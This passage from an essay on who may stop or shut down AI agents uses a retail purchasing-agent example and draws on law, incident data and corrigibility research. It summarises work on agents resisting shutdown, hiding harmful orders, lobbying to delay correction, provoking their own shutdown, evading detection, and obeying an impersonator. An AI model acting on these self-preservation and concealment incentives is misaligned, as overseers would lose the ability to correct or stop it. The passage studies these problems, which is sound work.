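An operator seldom needs permission to switch off its own system, so in many cases the missing authority was presumably someone else's power to make it do so. Perez's example is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. American courts kept using it for bail and sentencing after critics had documented its errors and racial skew, and no institution had the job of suspending it. Cases like this support the risk-based justification, because nobody else could stop the system when the people entitled to stop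 it did not.

Agentic systems are the exception, with technology missing in 30 of 35 incidents. But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, which is too few to conclude much about an agent that orders stock. Agentic systems were also the most likely to be halted, in 32% of incidents compared with 18% for non-agentic systems. That may reflect greater caution about autonomous machines or greater danger from them, and Perez says he cannot determine which from his evidence.

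The split between law and technology is less solid than the figure of 80%. One coding rule treated deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap, and both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Someone who thinks the real obstacle is that platforms cannot reliably screen such content would classify many of those cases as technological gaps instead. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. Because the database depends on public reports, it probably misses many systems that someone quietly stopped before they did damage.

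The 80% is also not a failure rate, because the study did not measure the losses that stopping would have caused or prevented. In one of the 972 incidents, a security robot in a California shopping mall bumped into a small child, leaving a scrape and some bruising, and then continued its patrol. The collision was over before anyone could have reached a switch. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez does not count a withdrawal after the harm is done as a stop.

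### Conditions on the authority

Authority that comes from preventing harm has limits that an owner's does not, and most of them follow from the test.

Whoever stops the agent needs evidence to estimate p. If a retailer normally places forty orders a day and places nine thousand between ten and midnight, the supplier has evidence. A general feeling that AI agents are dangerous isn't enough to estimate p for this one. Mill faced a similar problem with poisons, which people buy for good purposes as well as for murder. He proposed that the seller record the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose, so that honest customers could still buy poison and investigators would have a record to use. The equivalent for agents would be a log that the agent cannot alter, which would cost the operator little and give other people evidence for deciding whether to stop the agent.

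The stop must also be proportionate, so passing the test is not enough if a narrower measure does better. In the example, shutting down the server removes 90% of the expected harm and costs $50,000, for a net gain of $130,000. If revoking one login would remove 80% of the harm for $5,000, the net gain would be $155,000. The server should then be left running, even though shutting it down would be better than doing nothing.

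Adding up costs in this way ignores who bears them. McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, imagines a victim who can save himself either by breaking his attacker's arm or by a method that does less harm in total but injures an innocent bystander. McMahan thinks the victim should break the arm, because the attacker, unlike the bystander, has made himself liable to that harm. By the same reasoning, a shutdown that costs the retailer $50,000 may be better than one that costs the developer's other customers $40,000. The comparison is not exact, since a retailer whose well-tested agent fails overnight has been unlucky rather than wicked. Still, the retailer chose to run the agent and expected to profit from it, and the other customers had no part in that decision.

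The test also shows when risk no longer justifies stopping an agent. If a repair cuts the probability of harm from 2% to 0.1%, stopping the agent is worth only $9,000, which no longer justifies the same $50,000 cost. The test doesn't settle who must show that the repair has worked. After two battery incidents in January 2013, Boeing 787s could not fly again until their operators had modified the battery system, which put the burden on the operators. Perez recommends something closer to the opposite for emergency orders against AI agents, which would expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that they were necessary. The aviation rule suits a proven defect, but an expiry date seems fairer when someone has acted quickly on a suspicion.

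Finally, the permission can become a duty. Mill says only that a person who sees a crime in preparation is not bound to look on. In Hohfeld's terms, this gives her a liberty: she may intervene but does not have to. A liberty would have changed nothing in the 340 incidents where somebody could have stopped the system and did not. A duty is easiest to defend when the harm is serious, stopping it requires little sacrifice from the person, and nobody else is better placed. A cloud company meets those conditions if it has received a credible warning and can stop the agent by suspending one account, but a stranger who would have to break into a server does not.

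### Guesses about rare catastrophes

The test works best for harms that happen often enough to count. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the probability may be little more than a guess, and the result depends heavily on that guess. If a shutdown removes 90% of the risk, a one-in-10,000 chance of $10 billion of harm justifies spending up to $900,000 on the shutdown, while a one-in-a-million chance justifies only $9,000. Nobody has data to distinguish these two cases, so anyone who wants an agent stopped can justify it by imagining a large enough disaster. Mill thought the power to prevent crimes was much easier to abuse than the power to punish them, for the related reason that almost any legitimate freedom makes some offence easier to commit.

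Leaving the agent on also relies on a guess, that the probability of harm is low enough to ignore, so uncertainty alone does not favour the owner. People can insist on evidence about the particular agent, such as an attempt to get out of its test environment, before they give weight to a large imagined harm. They can also start by pausing the agent. Pausing it for an hour while someone reads the logs usually causes little disruption and replaces some of the guessing with information.

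Insisting on evidence is also dangerous. Perez notes that a more capable system may be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would detect and confining itself to the rest. If so, a shortage of warning signs would not mean that the system was safe. The objection therefore succeeds in part. The test gives usable answers about false orders and similar harms, but for unprecedented catastrophes it mostly helps people find which number they disagree about. The decision then depends on how much risk they are willing to impose on others.

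### Harm done by stopping

Perez uses the 2013 rail disaster in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, to show that halting something safely includes securing it. One night that July, a train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above the town, held by hand brakes and by air brakes that needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and breakers, following the railway's instructions. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people.

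An agent may also be doing work that people depend on. Suppose the retailer has pharmacies in its shops, and the agent flooding the supplier with false orders also reorders their insulin. In principle the test already allows for this, because C includes every loss that a shutdown causes. But the person who decides has to know about those losses, and the supplier, which has the best view of the false orders, doesn't know that the agent also reorders insulin.

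This is a good reason for outsiders to prefer narrow measures, such as blocking the orders they can see. It is also a reason to separate the job of recommending a shutdown from the job of ordering one. Chemical plants have the same difficulty, since an abrupt halt can cause the explosion or leak that workers fear, and only trained operators know the safe sequence of steps. After a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one, so an employee who smells gas can speak up without knowing how to shut the unit down safely.

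### A licence to meddle

A competitor with a grudge might call the retailer's agent dangerous and shut it down before Christmas. His motive makes his evidence less trustworthy, but it does not by itself make the shutdown wrong, because the shutdown protects the supplier equally well no matter who does it or why. Honest people would also sometimes shut the agent down needlessly because they mistook a large promotion for a malfunction.

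The test can account for this if people apply it to the rule as well as to the single case. Suppose that a justified stop brings a net gain of $130,000, as in the example, and that a mistaken stop of a harmless agent loses $50,000. If the rule lets so many people intervene that only one stop in ten is justified, every ten stops produce a net loss of $320,000. The rule does more good than harm only if at least 28% of the stops are justified. So a person may be right about a particular agent and still belong to a group that should not have the authority to stop agents.

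Limiting who can stop a dangerous machine can also cause harm. Washington's transit authority once kept quiet about the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. London publicises its emergency controls and fines people who use them without reasonable cause. The law of necessity likewise sets conditions on interfering with someone else's property. On a railway, a passenger may pull the alarm, but the driver and the controllers decide how and where the train stops.

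The railway's arrangement is probably the best model for the retailer, because it uses what the supplier knows without letting the supplier decide alone. The supplier would need a quick way to warn the cloud company, and the cloud company would need the authority to act on it while the retailer is asleep.

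## What arguments for corrigible agents assume about who is in charge

The supplier's warning and the cloud company's authority to act on it are of little use if the agent keeps itself running. AI safety researchers have worked for more than a decade on how to build agents that accept shutdown. They usually call the person who can shut the agent down "the human" or "the programmers" and say little about how that person came to have this power. Yet their arguments hold only if that person has certain knowledge and interests, and an owner may lack both.

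### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

An agent can have a reason to stay on without fearing death. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." If the retailer's purchasing agent aims to keep the shelves full, it cannot do so while it is off. Once it can foresee a shutdown and do something about it, preventing the shutdown becomes one more way to keep the shelves full.

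Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, add that an agent has the same kind of reason to protect its goals. Suppose the retailer made a mistake in the agent's instructions and wants to correct it. The correction scores badly under the agent's existing instructions, so the agent may understand exactly what the retailer meant and still have no reason to accept the change. Soares and colleagues therefore want a corrigible agent to accept correction and shutdown, and also to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report it, and ensure that any agents it builds are corrigible too.

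An obvious remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. Say the agent scores 10 for a weekend of normal trading and 2 for shutting down when someone presses the button, and there is an even chance of a press. Its expected score is 6. If it hides its false orders from the retailer, its trading score drops to 9, but the chance of a press drops to 10%. Its expected score is then 8.3, so it hides the orders.

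Raising the reward for shutdown to 20 creates the opposite problem. If the agent leaves the button alone, it can expect 15. If it spends the same effort on provoking a press, raising the chance to 90%, it can expect 18.9. Soares and colleagues prove that whenever an agent has manipulative options like these, a low enough reward for shutdown will make it prevent the press and a high enough one will make it cause the press. In the second case, the agent might do harm on purpose so that someone shuts it down.

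A reward of exactly 10, which is what the agent would have earned by trading, removes both incentives. But an agent that is indifferent to the button has no reason to maintain the button. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, note that such an agent may neglect equipment it needs only for shutting down, or create other agents that ignore the button. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposes building agents whose goal is their own shutdown. If such an agent could escape human control, it would shut itself down before doing any harm. It might also manipulate people into shutting it down sooner, a risk Goldstein considers less serious than it sounds.

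### Three theorems about useful agents

Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* extends these results to a wider class of agents. Saying that an agent "prefers" something here means only that it reliably acts as if it did.

The first theorem shows that any agent meeting six conditions will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed, and will try to cause a press if it prefers one. Most of the conditions require only consistent choices and the ability to think one step ahead. A more substantial condition is that the agent has no objection to tampering with the button in itself.

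This result would not apply to an agent that had no preference about the button, but the second theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have one. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is neutral between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a long run with three facts to a short run with three, so it has a reason to prevent an early shutdown. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, the agent can be neutral about at most six. The proof assumes that the agent can rank any two outcomes or treat them as equally good, and Thornley is exploring whether agents that sometimes do neither would be safer.

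Tampering with shutdown takes time and effort, but the third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to avoid being shut down. For example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. An impatient agent might not bother to tamper, but it is of little use for long tasks.

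These theorems do not show that any existing agent meets their conditions. Thornley uses them to guide the search for a solution, because designers must make an agent violate at least one condition to be sure that it will leave the button alone. For each condition, Thornley found it unclear whether designers could train a useful agent to violate it, or unclear whether violating it would keep the agent open to shutdown. Testers have found that some current agents keep working after a genuine order to stop, and courts may come to treat this behavior as a product defect.

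The theorems don't depend on who wants to press the button. An agent that prefers to keep running has the same reason to stop its owner, a regulator or a thief from pressing it. Thornley also assumes that all humans want the same things, but says in a footnote that this is false and raises difficult questions. The assumption is harmless in a proof about agents, but it removes the disagreement that makes shutdown authority controversial, such as on Friday night, when the supplier wants the agent off and the retailer may want it on.

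### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) try to give the agent a positive reason to accept shutdown by making it uncertain about what people want. In their game, a robot has a plan worth some amount u to a human. The robot does not know u, but it has beliefs about how likely each value is. It can carry out the plan without asking, which is worth E[u] on average; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer by telling the human about the plan and waiting.

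A human who knows what the plan is worth to her allows it when u is positive and presses the off-switch when u is negative. Deferring therefore yields u or 0, whichever is larger, and its average value is E[max(u, 0)]. The larger of u and 0 is never less than u and never less than 0, and the same is true of the averages:

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0).

So the robot never does worse by deferring to such a human, and it does strictly better if it thinks the plan could turn out well or badly.

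Suppose the purchasing agent plans a very large order. There is an 80% chance that the order gains the retailer $10,000 because customers want the goods, and a 20% chance that it loses $20,000 because a fault has duplicated the demand data. Acting without asking has an expected value of $8,000 − $4,000 = $4,000. Deferring has an expected value of $8,000, because the retailer allows the good order and stops the bad one.

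The gain from deferring comes entirely from what the retailer knows. If somebody pressed the button at random, the agent would learn nothing about the order from the press, and it would do at least as well by deciding for itself whether to act or switch off.

Even knowledgeable people make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the order is good or bad. She allows the good order with probability 1 − e, which contributes 8(1 − e), and the bad one with probability e, which contributes −4e. Deferring is then worth 8 − 12e, and it loses its advantage when this falls to 4, at e = 1/3.

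The agent's confidence matters just as much. If it is 99% sure the order is good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e.

| How often the human errs | Deferring, agent 80% sure | Deferring, agent 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| 1 time in 10 | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| 1 time in 3 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| 1 time in 2 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Value of acting without asking | 4.0 | 9.7 |

The less confident agent has a reason to defer to anyone who errs less than a third of the time, but the confident one stops deferring once the human errs more than about one time in fifty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that in some cases an agent should not defer to a human who errs too often. They say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to show the toddler a big red off-switch. Their own model of human error gives an agent more reason to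 defer than the one above, because in it people err mostly when little is at stake.

An agent can also be confident and wrong, which is when people most need the off-switch. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure how to do it. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it doesn't consider that the aim itself might be a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that when the human is imperfectly rational, an agent that ignores uncertainty risks disabling its own off-switch.

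Making agents as uncertain as possible does not solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent with too little confidence accepts correction readily but produces less value, and that the loss grows when the agent has more options to choose from. A purchasing agent that asked about every box of soap would be safe, but the retailer would be better off without it.

### Why the right person may not be the owner

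Ownership plays no part in the off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the robot has reason to defer because it is uncertain about the human's preferences and the human is skilled at acting on them. Owners often have that skill in their own affairs, and if the retailer bears all the gains and losses from the order, it is a very good choice to control the off switch.

The retailer is a worse choice to defer to when other people bear the losses. Let u now be the total effect of the order on everyone. The retailer gains 10 in both cases. Nobody else loses anything in the good case, but the supplier loses 30 in the bad case, for a total of −20. A self-interested retailer allows the order in both cases, so deferring to it is worth 4, the same as if the agent had not asked.

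Deferring to the supplier may be no better. The supplier would stop the bad order but has no stake in the retailer's profits. If it also stopped half of the good orders as a precaution, deferring to it would be worth 4 as well. To get the full 8, the agent would have to defer to somebody who can tell good orders from bad and gives weight to both businesses. That person might be an employee of the retailer with a conscience, or a trusted third party.

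Someone who bases the authority to shut down an agent on ownership can reply that the agent should serve its owner, so u should measure only what the order is worth to the retailer. The mathematics works equally well on that reading, and many buyers would expect a product they paid for to serve only them. But then the game doesn't support the ownership argument, because the designer has already decided that only the owner's interests count, and the game shows only how to serve them.

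Knowledge matters as much as interests. Suppose that a sudden rush of orders comes from a genuine promotion 60% of the time and from a fault 40% of the time, with the same total gains and losses as before. An employee who sees only the rush would lose 2 on average by letting it continue, so she rationally presses the button every time. The agent can read the marketing department's emails, so it knows when the promotion is real. It gets 0 if it always defers to her, but averages 6 if it goes ahead without her whenever there is a promotion. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds, in a more general model, that even agents assisting perfectly rational people sometimes avoid shutdown. Surprisingly, allowing limited communication between them can make the agent defer less.

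This gives anyone who can shut the agent down a practical reason to want its logs and emails. The result is also uncomfortable because an agent that misunderstood the promotion would reason in the same way.

Carey and Everitt define safe shutdown in relation to a particular person. The agent must stop whenever she tells it to. It must ensure that she tells it to stop whenever, given the information she has, continuing looks worse for her than stopping. Stopping it must also always be acceptable to her, because an agent could otherwise escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. A purchasing agent that pharmacies depend on for insulin might fail this last condition even if it obeyed every order.

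Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions does the human no harm on average. They say explicitly that an agent has this property relative to a particular human and interaction, so the guarantee doesn't cover anyone else. The retailer's agent could satisfy the definition for the retailer and still ruin the supplier.

### Good judgement and authority

The off-switch game resembles the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, summarises Raz's account as the view that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. Similarly, the robot defers because it is trying to serve the human and does so better by following her decision than by relying on its own estimate.

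Rost also cites an objection that the philosopher David Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy": knowing better does not by itself give anyone the right to be in charge. A doctor may know better than her patient whether he should stop drinking, but she has no right to order him to stop. Similarly, a retired logistics manager who understands the supplier's business may be the best judge of the agent's orders, but nobody would conclude that he is in charge of the agent.

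A second difficulty is that the agent in the game judges for itself how reliable the human is, and stops deferring when she seems to make too many mistakes. But authority is most useful when the one receiving the order thinks it is wrong. If the night employee can stop the agent only when the agent calculates that deferring to her is better, she is in effect an adviser. People who want a dependable off-switch therefore need a rule about whose orders count that does not depend on the agent's opinion of them.

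### Who may press the button

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) designs an agent that accepts shutdown whether or not it trusts the human's judgement. In the paper's example, an agent runs a car factory and gains 2 units of utility for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until the public decides after long debate that petrol cars are a mistake and presses a button. From then on, the agent loses 2 units for each petrol car. The agent can foresee this and divert some production into lobbying to delay the decision.

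In Holtman's simulations, the uncorrected agent lobbied to delay the button press whenever it had any power to, and with enough power it put the press off for the whole life of the factory. The corrected agent never lobbied, however powerful it was. When the button is pressed, it receives a reward that makes up for what it would have earned otherwise. But because it plans as if the button will never be pressed, it may improve its petrol-car line just before the press and never use the improvement.

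The public controls this button, and Holtman suggests interpreting a button press as a new law against selling petrol cars and the agent's rewards as profit margins. The factory's owner would then lose money when the button is pressed, and might have welcomed the lobbying. Holtman makes the same point more generally when discussing policy, saying that an agent may exploit a loophole in its instructions in a way that society questions but that is very profitable for its owners. Holtman calls this an obvious conflict of interest and leaves open who may press the button and when.

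Holtman thinks owners would usually welcome a shutdown button because it limits their liability and the damage to their reputation. But if agents become fast and powerful enough, emergency services may need to press it without consulting the owner. Holtman adds that such conflicts are not new, and firefighters have indeed long broken down doors without the owner's permission. This precedent favours risk reduction over ownership as the justification for shutdown, because firefighters' authority to enter comes from the danger the fire poses.

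A corrigible agent of this kind does not take the owner's side in such a dispute, because it is indifferent to how long society takes to discover, discuss and correct what it is doing. This benefits the supplier, since the agent does not help a retailer hide a profitable fault to keep it running. However, the design leaves open whose press of the button should count.

### Legal responsibility as a third ground

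Holtman defines corrigibility by how the agent responds to "authorized parties", but someone still has to decide who is authorised. Anthropic faces the same question about its own models. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, puts safety first. Safety here means not undermining legitimate human efforts, including Anthropic's own, to oversee and correct Claude.

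The word "legitimate" presumably rules out someone who stole the model, but there is more than one reason to think Anthropic's oversight is legitimate. One is that Anthropic owns the model. Another is that the model may have faults nobody has found yet. Anthropic concedes in the constitution that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the document's ideals. This risk is a good reason to keep Claude open to correction, but it does not explain why Anthropic's employees should do the correcting. A university laboratory that found a fault would have an equally good reason to want it fixed.

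Legal responsibility, a third ground for authority, explains this better. On this view, whoever is legally responsible for an agent should have the final say over whether it runs, even if they own none of it. Bryson's argument from responsibility supports owners, but it applies equally well to people who own very little of the agent.

This ground also differs from the risk ground. A responsible firm may stop a harmless agent because insuring it costs too much, and the firm keeps its authority after a particular danger passes. This ground also simplifies the agent's task, since the agent can look for the person the law holds answerable instead of deciding who is wisest. Rost similarly requires that identifiable human institutions hold the authority to override any AI system that has a role in government.

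But bearing the cost of an accident does not always bring authority. A liability insurer pays for the damage a driver causes, but it may not take away her keys. A thief who crashes a stolen car is liable for the damage, but still has no right to drive the car. So it matters how a person came to be responsible. The law often holds people responsible because they already had control, as when a dog's keeper is held responsible for a bite because she was holding the lead. If the retailer is responsible because it controls the agent, that responsibility cannot be what gave it the right to control the agent. At most, it is a reason to let the retailer keep control while it remains liable.

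Responsibility is also a poor reason to stop other people from shutting the agent down. The retailer can fairly insist that nobody prevent it from doing so itself. But if the supplier shuts the agent down first, the retailer has less harm to answer for. The retailer may lose sales, but that is a business loss, which the ownership ground already covers.

Finally, a party can be responsible for a harm and unable to pay for it. If legal responsibility decided who had the final say on shutdown, that say could go to a firm that would go bankrupt before paying in full, and such a firm has a reason to run the agent too long.

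Responsibility better answers the narrower question of whose orders the agent itself should follow. A cloud company can shut down a server without the agent's cooperation. So even if the agent takes orders only from the parties responsible for it, outsiders and public authorities can still stop it by other means, as long as it does not resist them.

Theft is a good test of this division. Suppose someone copies a model's weights and runs the copy on a private machine. The copy should do no work for the thief, because none of the three grounds gives the thief a right to use it. But if the thief tells it to shut down, it should comply, because the developer would want the same thing and nobody is worse off. It also should not try to escape and return to the developer, because an agent that escapes whenever it concludes that the wrong person is in charge is dangerous even if it is usually right.

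### Checking who gave the order

An agent should not accept a stop order from just anybody. The agent that Perez describes came close to doing so when it obeyed a stranger posing as its owner. If a competitor fooled the retailer's agent this way in the week before Christmas, the shops would run out of stock, the records of the fraud might be gone, and the competitor would control the account.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether that person may have what she asks for. The agent in Perez's case failed at authentication because it relied on a display name, which anyone can change. An agent can also identify someone correctly and still grant a request it should refuse. The employee who sets the purchasing agent's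 weekly targets can prove who she is, but that does not entitle her to delete its records. Surapani and colleagues also describe the "confused deputy", an intermediary that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. An agent that gives a stranger the retailer's privileges is one example.

The stranger's instruction combined acts with very different risks. Pausing the agent usually loses a few hours of orders, and the retailer can reverse it. Deleting the files may be irreversible, and handing over privileges does nothing to stop the agent. So an agent could reasonably pause on weak evidence of who is asking, contact the retailer, and refuse to delete or hand over anything without much stronger proof. It would need a limit on unverified pauses, or the competitor could send a new request every hour. Where patients depend on the agent for insulin, even the first pause should wait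 until someone else has taken over those orders.

Holtman suggests a design that avoids some of these difficulties. A control centre regularly sends the agent a message permitting it to continue, signed with a secret digital key that the agent does not have. If the messages stop arriving, the agent responds as if someone had pressed the stop button. A stranger who wanted to keep the agent running would have to steal the key or break the encryption, which good security can make very difficult.

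This system requires proof of identity from the person who wants the agent to continue, whereas most require it from the person who wants to stop the agent. That makes sense if an agent that runs without permission is more dangerous than one that stops without cause, which is probably true of a purchasing agent. But anyone who can cut the agent's connection, including the competitor, can also shut it down. The retailer and the developer would also have to agree on which of them holds the key.

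## When developer, operator and user disagree about stopping an agent

The agent's parts belong to different people, and each owner has authority over its own part. If either the retailer or the developer owned the whole agent, the two could quickly settle which of them has the authority to stop it.

| Part of the purchasing agent | Who owns it | How the agent could carry on without it |
|---|---|---|
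| Model weights and the machines that run them | Developer | Use another developer's model |
| Licence to use the model | Retailer, on the developer's terms | Take a licence from another developer |
| Program that turns output into purchases | Retailer | Run a copy somewhere else |
| Server that runs the program | Cloud company, which rents it to the retailer | Switch to a backup server |
| Ordering portal | Supplier, which gives the retailer an account | Order by email |
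| Sales and stock data | Retailer | Order from old figures |
| Money and trading name | Retailer | It could not |

If ownership justifies shutdown, each owner may withdraw its part of the agent for any reason, so the agent runs only while all of them agree. The cloud company may take back its server because the agent is harming the supplier, or because another customer has offered more for the machine. But each veto covers only that owner's part, and the retailer can overcome most of the other owners' vetoes by replacing what they withdraw, perhaps by switching to another developer's model over a weekend. The retailer has the strongest veto because nobody can replace its money and name.

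Withdrawing a part can also hurt people who have no stake in the dispute. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from all its customers.

A business could not rely on an agent that ran on these terms, so the parties make contracts. If four owners each had a 2% chance of withdrawing in any month, the agent would have only a 38% chance of running for a year without interruption.

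### Promises and suspension clauses

In their contracts, the cloud company gives up its freedom to take the server back at will, and the developer promises to keep answering the program's requests. Suspension clauses restore some of the cloud company's freedom.

Contracts vary in how much reason a provider needs to suspend a service. *The Internet of Torts* (Crootof, 2019) quotes the 2018 terms for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, under which the company could suspend the service "at any time without notice". A provider with a clause like that needs no more reason to stop than an owner does. Contracts between businesses commonly list the grounds for suspension, such as unpaid bills, unlawful use or a threat to the provider's network. A clause about threats makes the authority to stop depend on risk, even in a contract between owners.

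The exact wording of the cloud company's contract affects whether its night technician may stop the server on Friday. If the contract lets the company suspend any customer who attacks another computer system, she could reasonably doubt that this is an attack, because the false orders arrive one at a time through a valid login. If the clause covers serious harm to third parties, she may stop the server once she knows about the harm. The supplier cannot make her do so, because it is not a party to the contract, and normally only the parties can enforce one.

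### The dispute over electronic self-help

Companies were disabling their customers' software long before AI agents existed. A software firm usually licenses its program instead of selling it, and if the customer stops paying, the firm may be able to disable the customer's copy remotely. Lawyers call this electronic self-help, because the firm enforces the contract itself without going to court.

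The use of electronic shut-off devices against customers was a major point of contention in the drafting of a US model law, the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana's guide of the same name. Without UCITA, the firm explains, customers were vulnerable to these devices and often had to negotiate protection from them. The drafters meant UCITA for every state, but only Virginia and Maryland adopted it.

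Section 816 of UCITA limits electronic self-help. Virginia's version, the Code of Virginia's *Limitations on electronic self-help*, bans it in mass-market transactions. Other licences can permit it only if the customer agrees to that term separately from the licence as a whole. The licensor must then give 45 days' notice to a person the customer has named, describe the alleged breach and provide a contact for discussing it. The customer can ask a court to forbid the shutdown even if the licence allows it.

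A licensor that breaks these rules must pay damages. Suppose it disables a retailer's program for a weekend without notice. The lost service might be worth $300 and the lost sales $50,000. Many licences exclude liability for knock-on losses such as lost sales, but in Virginia a customer who received no notice can recover those losses anyway.

Under Virginia law, even a licensor that gives proper notice may not disable the software if it has reason to know that this will cause substantial harm to public health or safety. If the retailer's agent orders insulin for pharmacies, a licensor that knows this is probably not allowed to switch it off over a debt. The customer cannot waive this protection in advance. The law therefore recognizes the licensor's rights in its software but lets danger to other people override them, so here risk is a reason against a shutdown.

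Section 816 is a sensible rule for unpaid bills but a very poor one for emergencies, because the purchasing agent, at 4,500 false orders an hour, would place nearly five million more during a 45-day notice period.

UCITA's section on self-help also fits AI agents less well than it fitted the software of 2000. It covers a licensor that disables the customer's copy, but a developer that runs the model on its own machines can simply stop processing the retailer's requests. The Code of Virginia's *Remedies* treats this separately, allowing a party to discontinue access after a material breach or whenever the agreement permits it. The 45-day notice applies only to self-help. A retailer with a copy of a program on its own server therefore has more protection than one that relies on a hosted model, even though both lose the same sales when they are cut off.

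### Cars that would not start

Software firms' customers mostly lost data and money, but Crootof studies companies that disable physical things, such as cars, locks and medical devices, through their internet connections. She calls this "remote interference" and includes ending a service that a device depends on. *Regulation through “bricking”* (Tusikov, 2019) uses "bricking" to mean deliberately impairing a product's software.

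Some American lenders fit cars with a device that blocks the starter and use it within days of a missed payment. Crootof cites reports of parents who could not take their children to an emergency room and of drivers whose cars shut down while idling at an intersection. One man said his lender repeatedly disabled his car although his payments were up to date, and he got home by rigging the starter with a screwdriver.

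A lender that sends someone to repossess a car must not breach the peace, and courts in Connecticut and New York have held that an owner's spoken protest can make the repossession unlawful. A driver has no chance to protest when the lender disables the car by radio signal. Crootof adds that repossession used to be expensive, so lenders often called first to negotiate, whereas a company that can disable cars automatically has little reason to call.

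Remote interference also has benefits. Disabling a car remotely can avoid a confrontation over repossession, and lenders with this option may lend to people they would otherwise refuse. Crootof accepts that a company may stop providing a subscription service when a customer refuses to pay, even if the device then becomes useless. Her main complaint is that companies can cause foreseeable injuries and rarely have to pay for them. Companies warn customers about remote interference in their contracts, which defeats most claims for interfering with property, and they often exclude liability for the results. She proposes that courts enforce fewer of these exclusions and treat every contract as including a promise to interfere only reasonably.

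### When a permitted shutdown is still wrongful

A provider that suspends an agent in breach of its contract acts wrongly under both the ownership and risk-reduction justifications, unless an emergency excuses the breach. The two justifications lead to different conclusions about suspensions that the contract allows.

Suppose the developer may suspend the retailer for any reason. If it cuts off the model on Friday night to end the flood of orders, both ownership and risk reduction support the decision. If it cuts off a harmless agent in the week before Christmas over a disputed bill, ownership still supports the decision, even though the bill could have waited until January and the developer is using the retailer's dependence on the agent to win an argument about money. Ownership would also support suspending the retailer because a manager criticised the developer in a newspaper, although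 this would prevent no harm.

Something close to the last case happened in 2017. A customer who had trouble with Garadget, an internet-connected garage door opener, left an angry comment and a one-star review. The inventor responded by blocking the device from his server. Crootof notes that this customer had not yet activated the opener, but a customer already using one might have found his garage locked or standing open.

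People who justify shutdown authority by ownership can argue that the customer accepted the terms and could have bargained for better ones. That argument is fair when a large retailer signs a contract with a cloud company, but much weaker when someone buys a garage door opener. It also doesn't apply to patients who rely on the retailer's insulin orders, because they never signed anything.

A contractual right to withdraw is best understood as settling whether a provider may leave, but not how it must do so. A landlord who is allowed to stop supplying a service may still have to warn the tenants, and Crootof notes that the notice landlords and utilities must give depends on the danger of cutting people off. Similarly, a developer that wants to end a contract should give the retailer time to move its orders elsewhere, unless the agent is doing serious harm.

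Making providers liable for wrongful shutdowns could also discourage justified ones. Suppose the cloud company earns $200 a month from the retailer's server, and a mistaken stop would cost the retailer $50,000. If there is a 10% chance that the orders are genuine, stopping the server exposes the company to an expected liability of $5,000, more than two years' revenue from that server. Leaving the server on probably costs the company nothing, so it will do that. A better rule would excuse a provider that made a reasonable mistake, paused the agent without deleting anything and told the retailer at once. The retailer would then bear the loss, which is hard if it did nothing wrong, but it could insure against the loss or plan its promotions with the cloud company.

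### Ranking the parties by risk

If the authority to stop an agent rests on reducing risk, people's priority depends on what they know, how safely they can stop the agent and what they lose if it continues, not on which parts they own. Perez finds that knowledge of an agent's risks and harms is divided among its developer, operator and users, and that the law provides no way to combine their accounts. The Friday night case is typical of this problem.

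| Party | What it knows at midnight | How safely it can stop the agent | What it loses if the agent continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee in the buying department | Little while asleep; once awake, can find out whether a promotion is planned | Can pause it and place urgent orders by hand | Very little |
| Retailer's managers | The same | Can also cancel its logins | Money spent on unwanted goods |
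| Cloud company | Nothing about the orders until somebody calls | Stops everything on the server, including insulin orders | Almost nothing |
| Developer | The requests reaching its model, if anyone looks | Can refuse one customer, but queued orders still go out | Some reputation |
| Supplier | The orders, and the customers it is turning away | Can block its own portal | Customers |

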